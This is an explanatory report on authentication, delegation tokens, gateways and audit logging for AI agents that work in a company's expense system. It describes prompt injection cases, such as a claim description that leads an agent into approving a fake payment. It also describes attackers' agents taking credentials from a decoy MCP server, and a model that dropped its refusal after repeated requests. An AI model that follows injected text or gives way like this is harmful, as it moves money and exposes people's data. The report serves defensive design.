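AWS has a stronger marker for agents that work through the MCP servers it runs. It adds the server's name to the log entry, alongside the developer's role, and the caller can't forge it. The investigator can then see whose access the request used and that it came through an agent's tool connection. But coding agents can usually also run commands on the developer's computer, and if an agent deletes the same file that way, the request reaches AWS without the marker. The customer must also turn on logging for the type of entry that carries the marker. A firm that runs its own MCP server has to add labels in its own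 code. Those labels appear only in the event that starts the session, so the investigator must use the session name to match later calls to that event.

### Stopping one agent out of three

Attribution also matters during an incident. Suppose the officer suspects at the end of the month that one of the three agents is approving claims it shouldn't. Revoking the shared key stops all three while managers are waiting for approvals and the finance director wants her report.

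The officer should revoke at once if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the suspicion is right, L is the further loss if it is right and the firm waits, and C is the cost of the interruption. If L is £10,000 and stopping all three agents costs £3,000, revoking is worthwhile only if p is above 30 per cent. If each agent had its own credential and stopping one cost £1,000, the threshold would be 10 per cent. An officer who is 20 per cent sure would reasonably wait if the agents share a credential, but would revoke at once if each had its own.

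Revoking the shared key doesn't end the problem either, because the firm will want its agents running again. If the administrator gives all three the new key, the faulty one restarts with the others. She could avoid most of the interruption by moving the two healthy agents to the new key before revoking the old one, but she can't tell from the finance system's log which agent is at fault.

The shared account also makes misuse harder to notice. Suppose the reporting agent normally reads 1,900 claims an hour and the other two read 50 each, and that the total of 2,000 typically varies by about 200 from hour to hour. If the expenses agent reads 250 claims in an hour, that is five times its normal number, and any simple alarm on that agent would catch it. In the combined traffic it is a rise of 10 per cent, no larger than the usual variation. METR's staff missed their stolen key for three weeks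 partly because heavy use was normal there. Surapani and colleagues recommend supplementing ordinary logs with monitoring software that learns each agent's usual behaviour, but this requires a record of which agent sent each request.

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster way to stop an agent. Their system checks an off switch every time an agent asks permission to act, so a stop takes effect at the next action rather than when a credential expires. The check has to be quick because every request waits for it. It also requires each agent to ask permission under its own identity, which three agents sharing one key don't do.

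### What HIPAA, PCI DSS and the EU AI Act require

The 200-person firm may not break any of these rules if it loses track of an expense claim, but a similar gap in its audit trail could break them if its agents handled patients' records or card payments, or made decisions that the EU classes as high-risk.

The Security Rule that the US health department issued in 2003 under HIPAA, the US health information law, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to give each user a unique name or number for identifying and tracking them. It also requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding electronic patient data. A clinic whose staff all reach patient records through one agent account, with no way to tell them apart, would struggle to show that it tracks its users. The rule's section on access expressly covers "software programs" as well as people, but the unique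 identification requirement applies to users, defined as persons or entities with authorised access. Whether the agent itself also needs a unique identity therefore depends on whether "entity" includes a program.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds firms through their contracts with banks and card companies. Version 4.0.1 requires a unique ID for every user and permits shared IDs only as an exception, for a limited time and with management's approval. Even then, the firm must be able to attribute every action to an individual user. For application and system accounts, firms must grant only the privileges each account needs and review its access periodically. If someone can log in to such an account interactively, the firm must also keep its password out of scripts and configuration files.

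Neither of those two sets of rules clearly fits an agent. It uses an application account, but a particular person is behind each request, as with a shared ID. Because the standard doesn't mention agents, a strict assessor could apply the rule on shared IDs and ask which employee was behind each action, while a lenient one could treat the account as an ordinary application account. Surapani and colleagues note that the audit requirements in HIPAA and PCI DSS were designed for single applications and single transactions, and neither explains how to follow a request through several agents.

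The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime so that their operation can be traced. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the organisation using the system. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not explicitly require the log to name the user. It explicitly requires logs to identify people only for certain systems that recognise individuals remotely from their faces or other physical features, and those logs must show who verified the results.

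These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections include Articles 12, 19 and 26. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope.

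An agent that answers questions about train fares is unlikely to be high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably is. Surapani and colleagues add that even a system in a listed field can avoid being classified as high-risk if it does only narrow or preparatory work and doesn't materially influence a decision, unless it profiles people. They also say that the Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it. A vendor who claims that the Act requires its particular kind of agent identity is overstating the law.

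### Whether the agent's own log is enough

A developer at the firm might object that none of this requires replacing the shared account with new credentials. Dana is already logged in to the agents' program, so the program can record her name, her request, every tool call and every result.

Much of this is right. With request numbers and complete logs, the officer could trace claim 20417 to Dana's session in minutes. Some of the evidence exists only in the agents' log, because the finance system never receives Dana's request for a list and cloud providers deliberately leave much of the content out of their logs. Google Cloud specifies that its log entries should never include user-generated data such as the contents of files. Only the agents' log can show that Carl's text came between Dana's question and the approval, so the firm would need that log even if every agent had perfect credentials.

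But the agents' log covers only requests that go through the agents' program, so a thief who uses a copy of the key elsewhere leaves no entry in it. The firm could search the finance system's log every day for entries with no match in the agents' log, since each one is either a gap in the firm's own logging or a sign that someone else has the key. If retries and lost entries are frequent, though, thefts would be hard to pick out.

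The log is also weaker evidence when people disagree about what happened. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a record which one party writes, stores and displays is adequate for fixing faults but not for settling a dispute about that party's behaviour. If Dana says the agent made the approval and the team that runs the agent says she asked for it, the team controls the main evidence. An agent that can write files might also damage the log, by accident or because of a prompt injection. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents record their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation.

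A hash chain can expose some tampering with an audit trail. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the match with the next one. Oswal and Cadeddu's product uses such a chain, signs the entries and lets customers check a copy with a separate tool. They admit that an operator who controls both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the whole chain, and that only someone with an earlier copy would notice. A chain also can't reveal a tool call that the program never logged. It is sensible to also send each entry immediately to a system that neither the agents nor their developers can change, so that the people who run the agents don't also keep the evidence.

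Complete logs also put privacy at risk. The log of Alice's question about hotel prices would contain all eleven claims the model read, including Bob's hospital appointment, and anyone allowed to investigate an agent could read them. Surapani and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive inputs, encrypting selected fields and restricting who may read the log and for what purpose. These measures all protect Bob, but some slow the officer's work.

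Even a complete, private log that nobody can alter comes too late to stop the payment. Dana's name would be in the agents' log, but the finance system approves claims without using her name, so it will approve the next £4,800 claim in the same way.

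## Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The finance system needs the user's identity in each request, in a form it can verify, to apply Dana's £1,000 limit or keep Alice out of Bob's claims. It also needs the agent's identity so that the security officer can stop one of the three agents without stopping the others. The permanent key contains neither identity, so delegation supplies both in a token, a small digital document that a trusted server signs for a particular use.

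OAuth, the standard behind the stolen Drift tokens, already has a procedure for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program exchanges the tokens it holds for a new one that suits its next request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 8693 in January 2020, years before firms began to connect language models to their finance systems.

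### Alice's train fare, with two proofs

Suppose the 200-person firm sets up an authorization server, a service that checks identities and issues tokens. Alice's question about her March train fare then goes through these steps.

1. Alice signs in at the authorization server. A page asks whether the expenses agent may read her expense claims, and she agrees.
2. The server issues a token with her identity to the agent's program. A field called "may_act" can name the expenses agent as a program that may act for her.
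3. The program proves its own identity to the server and gets a second token, which identifies the agent.
4. The model returns a search for Alice's March claims. The program sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for permission to read claims in the finance system.
5. The server validates both tokens, confirms that this agent may act for Alice, and returns a new token that works only at the finance system and only for five minutes.
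6. The program attaches the new token to the search, where it used to attach the permanent key.
7. The finance system checks the token, works out what this agent may do for Alice, returns the claims and writes both names in its log.

The model never needs access to any of the three tokens. The program has to prove its own identity at step 3 because, if the server accepted exchange requests from anyone, a thief with Alice's first token could trade it for others. In an example by Jones and colleagues, the program proves its identity with a stored secret. A workload identity is better proof, because a stored secret would put a permanent key back on the firm's servers.

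### What the token contains

The token from step 5 might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" },
  "aud": "https://finance.firm.example",
  "scope": "claims.read",
  "exp": 1776157500
}
```

The first line identifies the issuer, the firm's authorization server. The subject ("sub") is the person whose authority the request uses, and the actor ("act") is the program using it. The audience ("aud") is the one system that should accept the token. The scope allows reading claims and nothing else. The last number is the expiry time, 09:05 UTC on 14 April 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The server signs the whole token, so if anybody changes "alice" to "bob", the signature no longer matches and the finance system refuses the request.

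If the program sends only Alice's token at step 4, the result is impersonation. The new token lacks the "act" line, so the finance system can't distinguish the agent from Alice. Jones and colleagues treat impersonation as a legitimate option, and it is much safer than giving the agent Alice's password, because the token can still have a narrow scope and a short life. An impersonation token keeps Alice out of Bob's claims just as well as a delegation token does. But the log doesn't name the agent, and the firm can't give the agent less authority than its user.

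Even when the program sends both tokens, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token identifies the agent. A product can therefore support RFC 8693 and still issue impersonation tokens. An administrator who wants delegation should check that an issued token names the agent as the actor.

### The intersection rule

Let P be the set of actions the user may take, A the set the agent may take, and G the set granted for this task. The agent's effective permission is what all three have in common:

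E = P ∩ A ∩ G

RFC 8693 specifies which fields a receiving system may use in its decision. It leaves the policy to each firm and doesn't include this rule. The case for the rule is that each of the three sets blocks something the other two would allow.

| Request | User may (P) | Agent may (A) | Task grants (G) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks the expenses agent for her own claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
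| Alice asks it for Bob's claims | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Bob asks it for his own claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Dana asks it to approve a £900 claim | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Dana asks the approvals agent for a list, and Carl's text makes it try to approve his £900 claim | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The second and third rows have the same agent and scope, and the model may even write the same search. Only the subject differs, and it determines whether the search returns Bob's claims. In the last row, only the task's grant stops the payment, because Dana had asked for a list.

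If every employee files ten claims a month, the finance system gains 24,000 claims a year, and the shared account can read them all. Alice may read 120 of them. A grant limited to her March claims lets the agent read only ten. The scope "claims.read" has no field for a month, so an agent with that scope can read all 120.

### The finance system has to enforce it

The token only carries facts, and the finance system has to use them to limit what it returns. If the system checks the signature, finds "claims.read" and returns every record that matches the search, Alice can read Bob's claims just as she could through the shared account. The same happens if a developer adds the new tokens at the front of the system but leaves the old service account running the database queries behind it.

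On each request, the finance system has to confirm the signature and issuer, reject a token with another system's audience or a past expiry time, look up what Alice may currently do, look up what the expenses agent may do, and apply the scope. It must then copy the subject and the actor into its own log:

`2026-04-14T09:01:12Z user=alice agent=expenses-agent action=claim.search claimant=alice result=allowed`

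"Allowed" now refers to Alice's permissions as well as the agent's, which the old log line could not offer.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) covers guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute that puts the check in the same place. They would limit the query to the user's permissions and filter the results before they reach the model. If the user couldn't open a record through the normal application, they say, the agent acting for that user shouldn't get it either. They also recommend refusing every tool call that no rule expressly permits.

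This takes work in every system that the agents use. The firm can move some of the decisions to a central policy service, and Fisher and Galluzzo point to AuthZEN, a standard way for systems to request those decisions. The finance system must still make those requests and enforce the decisions. RFC 8693 doesn't help if the system's maker built it to accept only a permanent key.

### Two proposals for agents

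*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) sets a higher standard, under which an outside party must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions the action requires. The paper proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect (a login standard built on OAuth) with credentials that also describe the agent, including its limitations.

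One example is a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it could do everything a doctor can, but the agent can't process video and so misses a specialist's recorded assessment. If the credential had disclosed this limitation, the portal could have requested human review. Somebody would have to vouch for the description of the agent's limitations, though. A portal can check who signed it, but the signature doesn't prove that the agent's maker tested the software properly. The portal's developers would also have to decide how to handle each kind of limitation.

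Their proposal for spending is easier to enforce. The booking service would store the user's card and apply an explicit spending limit. If the user instead put the card number and a budget in the agent's prompt, staying within the budget would depend on the model.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is more cautious about what firms can already do. It finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent operates inside one organisation while its user is present, as with Alice's question. These methods may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work unattended or serve several people at once. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

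South also identifies agents that this approach does not cover. An agent that operates a web browser can click through the finance system's pages in a session where Dana has already logged in. It doesn't request a token, so the authorization server cannot limit it, and the finance system cannot distinguish its actions from Dana's.

### MCP's rules and the second connection

MCP began without authentication. Its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth that protects against attackers who intercept a login code. Under the June 2025 MCP specification, authorization is still optional, and servers that run as local programs on a user's computer should take their credentials from the environment instead of through OAuth, so the credential may well be the same permanent key.

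When an agent uses MCP, its program calls an MCP server, which then calls the finance system. Both connections need to be secured. The June 2025 MCP specification requires the server to accept only tokens meant for it and forbids it from passing them on.

Forwarding Alice's token works only if the finance system accepts a token whose audience is the MCP server. A system that does this will probably accept tokens meant for other servers too, and then anyone who runs one of those servers can use Alice's token for that server to read her claims. The MCP server should instead exchange her token for a new one whose audience is the finance system. Jones and colleagues give an example of the same exchange with an ordinary web service, whose new token lasts one minute.

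The ban does not specify a replacement. In October 2025, South found that MCP had not fully standardised how a server authenticates to the next system, so developers often wrote their own method. A customer therefore can't assume that Alice's identity reaches the finance system just because a product supports MCP, because the server may check her token and then use one shared key for everybody.

MCP also let any client program register itself and receive credentials. An agent can then connect to a new tool without an administrator, but South warns that this fills the server with anonymous clients. An "act" field is of little use if the agent chose its own name and nobody checked it. The firm should register its three agents by hand for its finance system.

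### Drafts and NIST's project

Different vendors can describe the same delegation in different ways. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications provide the parts but no consistent way to combine them, so companies rely on their own conventions. His draft has separate token fields for the application, the user and the particular agent, which products often conflate. If the firm registers one application called "staff-assistant" and runs all three agents in it, the officer needs the agent field to tell which of them acted.

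The draft is one person's proposal to the IETF, which had not adopted it. It was due to expire on 1 November 2026, because such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. A buyer should be suspicious of the claim that a product "supports the IETF standard for agents", because this profile is not a standard, although RFC 8693 is.

Fisher and Galluzzo mention other work that builds on OAuth. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents, and are meant to narrow it at each step. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let a company's login service vouch for Alice to software that another company runs. Each helps only if both ends of a connection support it.

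NIST's project is also at an early stage. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the agency's February concept paper starts from the premise that agents should be identifiable entities, not anonymous automation under shared credentials. In the paper, NIST asks whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

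The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, has released a summary of those comments on the project's resource hub. It is easy to confuse with *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which covers a different NIST consultation on agent security. Commenters in that consultation widely agreed that basic security practices still apply to agents but need adapting.

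In November 2026, the page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" and invited feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that federal agencies must use in place of "AI" under a September 2026 executive order, according to Biometric Update. The new title therefore doesn't mean that the project now covers more advanced systems.

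*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out the ten principles that guide the project. According to Biometric Update, they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. A practice guide with tested example systems is due to follow, but firms can already apply NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens in general from misuse, which it finalised on 15 September (NIST, 2026).

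### When a scope is too coarse for the task

The "read claims" scope covers 120 of Alice's claims when she asked about one train fare. Requesting one token for several systems makes the excess worse. Under RFC 8693, a token with several scopes and several audiences grants every scope at every audience. Suppose an agent needs to read claims and write calendar entries, and it requests one token with "read" and "write" for both systems. It gets four permissions instead of the two it needs, including permission to change claims. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

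For finer limits, Fisher and Galluzzo point to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension in which a program describes the access it wants in detail:

```
{
  "type": "expense_claims",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "claimant": "alice",
  "month": "2026-03"
}
```

This narrows the grant to ten claims, provided the finance system's developers have built it to enforce a limit by month. If the model fills in the request's fields after reading Carl's claim, text in that claim may lead it to request broader access. The program can instead fill them in from Alice's question before the agent opens any documents, or choose from a few templates that an administrator wrote for common tasks.

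South and colleagues propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules. A model might misread "only look at March", but an auditor can read the resulting rule, and the finance system applies it the same way every time. This is better than leaving the sentence in a prompt, but it doesn't settle what to grant for "deal with whatever is waiting". South concedes that granting flexible agents their permissions in advance conflicts with least privilege. For such a task, the firm has to accept either a broader grant or more interruptions.

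### Users who approve by reflex

Frequent authorization requests wear people down, and South expects users to face thousands of them as agents multiply. If Dana gets forty requests a day and needs half a minute to read each one properly, reading them all takes 20 minutes, while clicking "allow" on each without reading takes less than a minute in total.

Part of the answer is to ask users for approval less often. Inside a company, an administrator can allow the expenses agent to read each employee's own claims, so Alice never needs a consent page for that. Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans", in which the user reviews a whole sequence of actions at once. Dana might approve a plan to pay her team's train fares up to £100 each and £500 in total today, and review everything else individually. If the authorization server puts those limits in the grant and the finance system enforces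 them, carelessly approving the plan costs at most £500.

Rittenhouse and Johnson would send high-impact actions to a person, however confident the model is, and let low-impact ones run unattended. This saves Dana's attention for the few payments where it might make a difference. It works only if the firm sorts actions by their consequences. Even then, an attacker who can see the £100 limit will submit claims for £99 to avoid review.

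MCP's elicitation feature, which lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, carries another risk. A malicious or badly designed server could use it to ask Dana for her password and then impersonate her. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance, but a user who is used to filling in these prompts may not notice that the request is improper.

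### Tasks that continue after the user leaves

Dana's approvals agent processes routine claims at 2 a.m., when she has no open session and her first token has expired. OAuth's usual solution is a refresh token. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue one in most token exchanges, but they allow one when the user is absent. A refresh token that lasts for months brings back the danger of a permanent key, as in the Drift theft.

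An exchanged token can also outlast the token it came from. Suppose Dana resigns and the administrator closes her login at noon, ten minutes after the agent obtained a token that lasts an hour. RFC 8693 does not require the server to cancel the agent's token, so it may work until 12:50. If the finance system looks up Dana's permissions on every request, it finds none after noon, so the agent can no longer act for her. If the system relies on the token alone, the agent can keep approving claims on her behalf until the token expires.

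The authorization server can instead keep a record of the standing task, with Dana's name, the agent, the limits and an end date. Each night the agent proves its identity and requests a fresh token that lasts a few minutes. Before issuing it, the server checks that Dana still works at the company and that the record is still valid. If her limit has dropped from £1,000 to £500 since she set up the task, the finance system applies the lower figure. This is still standing access, but Dana can see it and the administrator can delete it without stopping the other agents. A quarterly reminder to renew her standing tasks would catch any that Dana has forgotten.

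### Agents that pass work to other agents

An agent can hand part of a task to a second agent, which then exchanges the first agent's token for its own. The new token records the chain by putting one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "approvals-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "expenses-agent" }
}
```

Here Dana asked the expenses agent a question, and it passed the work to the approvals agent. The outer actor is the approvals agent, which is making the request. Under RFC 8693, the finance system must base its decision on that actor and on the token's top-level fields. The inner actor, the expenses agent, is listed for information only. This helps an investigator, but the expenses agent's limits no longer apply.

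The expenses agent is not allowed to approve payments, but Dana and the approvals agent are. If the authorization server gives the approvals agent a token with the scope to approve, the expenses agent can obtain an approval through it that it could not have made itself. An agent with fewer permissions can therefore use the authority of one with more, which makes the second agent a confused deputy even though its token is valid.

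The server can prevent it by never letting a grant grow. If G₁ is the first agent's grant, A₁ the set of actions that agent may take, and G₂ the second agent's grant, the server should require

G₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ A₁

The expenses agent held only "claims.read", so the approvals agent gets at most that permission and the payment fails. RFC 8693 permits a narrower token at each exchange but doesn't require one, and South finds that chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for this narrowing. A firm with one authorization server can add that requirement itself. When the second agent belongs to another company, each company's server has to trust the other's tokens and apply the same requirement. Transaction Tokens and similar drafts have yet to settle this problem in practice.

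The chain also depends on every agent making its own exchange. If the expenses agent hands its bearer token to a helper, the helper can use it, and the log will show the expenses agent instead of the helper.

### One agent, a group of users

When the expenses agent is in a chat channel with Dana and the nine people in her team, it is unclear whose permissions P should contain. Dana may read the claims of all ten people, while each of the others may read only their own.

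If the agent uses the permissions of whoever asks, Dana can get a correct answer about Carl's claims, and the other eight team members will read it. If the agent uses only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares, it is safe, but no single claim is visible to all ten members, so P is empty and the agent can't answer anything about claims. Combining everyone's permissions recreates the shared account on a smaller scale.

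South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a group, since OAuth and OpenID Connect were designed for individual users. For now the most sensible arrangement is for the agent to use the asker's token and send anything it retrieves with that token to the asker privately. The agent would post in the channel only what every member may read, such as the rules on train fares. That has to include members who join later, because they may be able to scroll back. The team loses some of the benefit of a shared assistant, and a team that discusses its claims openly may find the arrangement fussy.

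### Harm within the permission

Dana asks the approvals agent to approve her team's routine claims. Carl submits a £900 claim for a trip he never took, with a description that leads the model to treat it as routine. Dana may approve £900, the agent may approve payments, and the task permits approvals, so the finance system accepts the payment and correctly logs Dana's name and the agent's.

Narrower grants reduce the loss. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that an agent need not inherit all its user's authority. Dana's agent, for example, could have a limit of £100 where she has £1,000. According to Biometric Update, NIST's answer to the confused deputy problem combines four measures, none of which is meant to be enough alone: delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the model, and access decisions that are always the same for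 the same request.

Help Net Security adds Rittenhouse and Johnson's advice not to let one agent do all three of the following: hold sensitive data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. That would stop many leaks, but it does little about Carl, whose money arrives through an ordinary payment rather than a message to a stranger.

The firm's accountants already have a better check for payments. The finance system can automatically approve only claims that match a charge on the company card or an invoice from the train operator, and leave the rest for Dana. Even if Carl's description influences the model, it can't create a matching charge, so a claim without one would still go to Dana.

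## Short-lived credentials, gateways and the place left for service accounts

To exchange Alice's token, the expenses agent's program still has to prove its own identity, and workload identity lets it do so without a stored secret. If the firm depends on software that accepts only a permanent key, it can use a credential gateway. The monthly spending report runs on a schedule, with nobody signed in whose token the agent could exchange, so it may still be a job for a service account.

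### How a program gets an identity without a password

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity. The platform that runs a program checks what the program is and where it is running, then issues it a short-lived identity document. The 200-person firm could use SPIFFE as follows.

1. An administrator writes a rule. Any program that runs from the approved expenses-agent package, on the firm's own servers and under a particular operating system account, gets the name `spiffe://firm.example/agent/expenses`. The rule contains no secret.
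2. The program starts and asks a small helper program on the same machine for its identity, without sending a password.
3. The helper gets the facts it needs from the operating system, so the program can't simply claim them.
4. An identity service compares the facts with the rule and signs a document with the name, a public key and an expiry time. The matching private key stays on the machine.
5. When the program connects to the authorization server, it presents the document and proves that it has the private key without sending it. The server proves its own identity in the same way.
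6. Before the document expires, the helper gets a new one.

Oswal and Cadeddu, whose product works this way, let these credentials expire within minutes. They revoke an agent's identity by not renewing it. Developers never receive a key, so they can't accidentally paste one into a chat message or publish it on GitHub.

Some secrets remain even with SPIFFE. Anyone who steals the identity service's signing key can issue any identity in the firm. An intruder who controls the agent's server can ask the helper for fresh documents, as METR's intruder might have done with short-lived tokens. SPIFFE also allows documents to be issued as bearer tokens, which work for anyone with a copy until they expire. Palo Alto Networks' *Why Cryptographically Verifiable SPIFFE Identity is Key to Scaling AI Agents* (2026) promotes a product that issues SPIFFE identities and also stores and rotates permanent keys,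 because those are "not going away any time soon".

### What the document leaves out

The document identifies the program and contains nothing about Alice. If the expenses agent serves her at 9:01 and Bob at 9:02, it presents the same document both times. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram writes that workload identity establishes which service is acting more than whom it is acting for. He works for WSO2, which sells identity software, and proposes adding a token that names both the user and the agent.

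Palo Alto Networks also recommends combining SPIFFE with OAuth for agents that act for a person. But it praises audit logs that always record the agent's SPIFFE name as the subject. From such a log, the security officer could tell that the approvals agent paid Carl's £4,800 claim, but not that Dana was using the agent.

If the firm runs all three agents inside one application, the platform issues only one name, so the firm has to run them separately to get three names.

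A valid document also doesn't show that the program is behaving well. Oswal and Cadeddu give the example of an agent that authenticates correctly the day after someone replaced one of its components with a compromised version. A stricter rule at step 1 that checks a fingerprint of the whole package would catch a component swapped inside it. The check wouldn't catch the instruction in Carl's claim or a change in the tool descriptions that an outside MCP server sends, because neither is part of the package.

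### A gateway that keeps the key

If the finance system's maker supports only the permanent key, the firm can put a credential gateway between the agents and the system so that no agent needs the key.

1. The administrator creates a new key, stores it in the gateway and revokes the old one, since copies of the old one are still in files and in GitHub's history.
2. Alice signs in and asks about her train fare. The expenses agent's program connects to the gateway with its workload identity and a token that identifies Alice.
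3. The model returns a search for Alice's March claims, and the program sends it to the gateway without any finance key.
4. The gateway checks the user, the agent and the action. Its rules might let Alice search through the expenses agent, but only for her own claims.
5. The gateway adds the key and sends the search to the finance system.
6. It records both names with a request number and returns the results.

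The finance system's log still contains only the service account's name, so the officer has to check the gateway's log to find Alice's name. If the finance system allows it, the firm should also make it accept the key only from the gateway's network address. Otherwise a copy of the key would still work from anywhere.

Some products instead store a key centrally and hand it to the agent when a task needs it. Anyone who has taken control of the agent might then get the key too. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes a decoy MCP server with a tool that gave out cloud credentials. An attacker's agent found the tool and tried the credentials in less than 10 seconds. If a gateway adds the key itself, an intruder who controls the agent can make only the requests that the gateway's rules permit.

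Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration on the company's lab systems in which an agent investigated a server for a security analyst. The analyst signed in, and the agent exchanged a token that named them both. A gateway then obtained a short-lived certificate and opened the connection, so the agent never held a credential it could read. The server could be reached only through the gateway. Connecting took 37 seconds, and the server deleted the agent's temporary account when the session ended.

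When asked to exceed its limits, the model reliably refused to read the server's password file. It also refused at first to analyse a program's memory, which sounds like ordinary investigative work, but agreed after a few attempts. A fixed rule on the server still blocked the command. This is one vendor's demonstration of its own product, but it clearly shows that a fixed rule can block an action after the model's judgement has failed.

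### A user who acts through a service account

The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe in their August 2026 paper was a response to inconsistent access control across their company's MCP servers. Teams had built dozens of these servers, some with no authentication, some with one key for every caller and a few with full OAuth. When an employee left, the company had to contact every team to remove that person's access.

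The main example is a server for Office 365, Microsoft's email and calendar software. An employee who asks for a summary of unread mail must see only their own mailbox. A nightly job that compiles the team's calendar runs with no employee present, and it must not be able to pose as one. Both use the same server, but the gateway handles them differently.

The gateway obtains a token for the employee and keeps it. The employee's software gets only a session reference, which the gateway matches to the token on each call. The email system receives a credential with the employee's identity and applies the employee's own permissions.

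The nightly job signs in to the gateway with a service account, and no user identity is involved. The gateway then adds the key that an administrator loaded in advance for the system behind it. The job never has that key, but it does have its service account's password. It presents the password through an OAuth method that OAuth 2.1, the stricter version MCP uses, leaves out. Workload identity would be a better way to sign in, because the job would no longer have to store a secret.

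The hardest case is when an employee is present but the system behind the gateway accepts only a service account. The gateway looks up the user from the session and checks whether that person may act through the account. It attaches the account's credential only after that check passes, and it logs both identities.

Alice and Bob would both pass that check, so it doesn't stop either of them from accessing the other's claims. In Kumar and colleagues' design, the gateway decides whether someone may reach a tool, and the system behind it decides which data they may access. This works well when that system receives the user's identity. When it receives only a service account's identity, the firm has to depart from the design and put a rule about claimants in the gateway, as in step 4 above.

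Kumar and colleagues describe their experience but report no measurements of incidents, errors or delays. They report that one query was enough to tell security reviewers what every agent had done for every user in the past month. They found the technology easier than persuading every team to send its traffic through the gateway, which has no control over a server that a team connects directly.

### What a gateway can check and what it costs

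An ordinary web gateway can allow or block a route, such as the address for approving payments. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the inputs usually matter most, such as how much money the agent is moving and to whom. If a rule lets Dana's agent reach the payments address, the gateway will allow a payment of £4,800 as well as one of £90.

A gateway that reads the inputs can enforce Dana's £1,000 limit, but somebody has to write and maintain that rule for each tool. The firm is still copying rules, as it would in the agents' own code, but into one gateway instead of three agents. A tool that accepts any database query is equally hard to check in the gateway and in the agents' code, so the firm should replace it with one that has a separate field for the claimant.

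A gateway also handles the traffic of all three agents, so it can keep a running total across their requests and stop Dana's approvals at £500 a day. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps in existing methods, along with enforcing permissions at the moment of each tool call.

The clearest drawback is that the gateway collects the firm's keys in one place. If a firm has 40 keys in 40 places, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99^40), and the expected loss is 0.4 keys a year. If the firm moves them all into a gateway with a 1 per cent annual chance of a breach, the expected loss is still 0.4 keys, but the firm loses either none or all 40. If attackers seek out the gateway and raise its chance of a breach to 3 per cent, the expected loss triples. The gateway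 therefore lowers the expected loss only if a breach is less likely than a leak of the average key. That is a reasonable hope when the average key sits in a configuration file, but less so if anyone on the internet can reach the gateway.

The gateway can also stop working. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a security control should refuse every request when it fails, and they accept that this stops every agent behind it. If the gateway is down for one hour in a thousand, all three of the firm's agents lose access to the finance system for almost nine hours a year.

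A silent failure is worse. A component meant to verify records in Oswal and Cadeddu's system verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A firm can guard against this by sending the gateway a daily request that it should refuse, such as a search by Alice for Bob's claims.

Oswal and Cadeddu also report that their system adds delay and work. Each action waits for a trip across the network, a policy decision and a write to storage. Every agent needs a helper program to obtain its identity, which they call the biggest obstacle to adoption they have met. The first agent takes several times as much code as one without controls, although later agents can reuse most of it.

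### Attacks on exposed gateways

From 3 October to 5 November 2026, AWS's network of decoy systems captured requests from attackers' agents running on ARTEX, the framework behind some of the thefts from GitHub. The requests included the agents' working memory of their campaigns. Amazon reported on them on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

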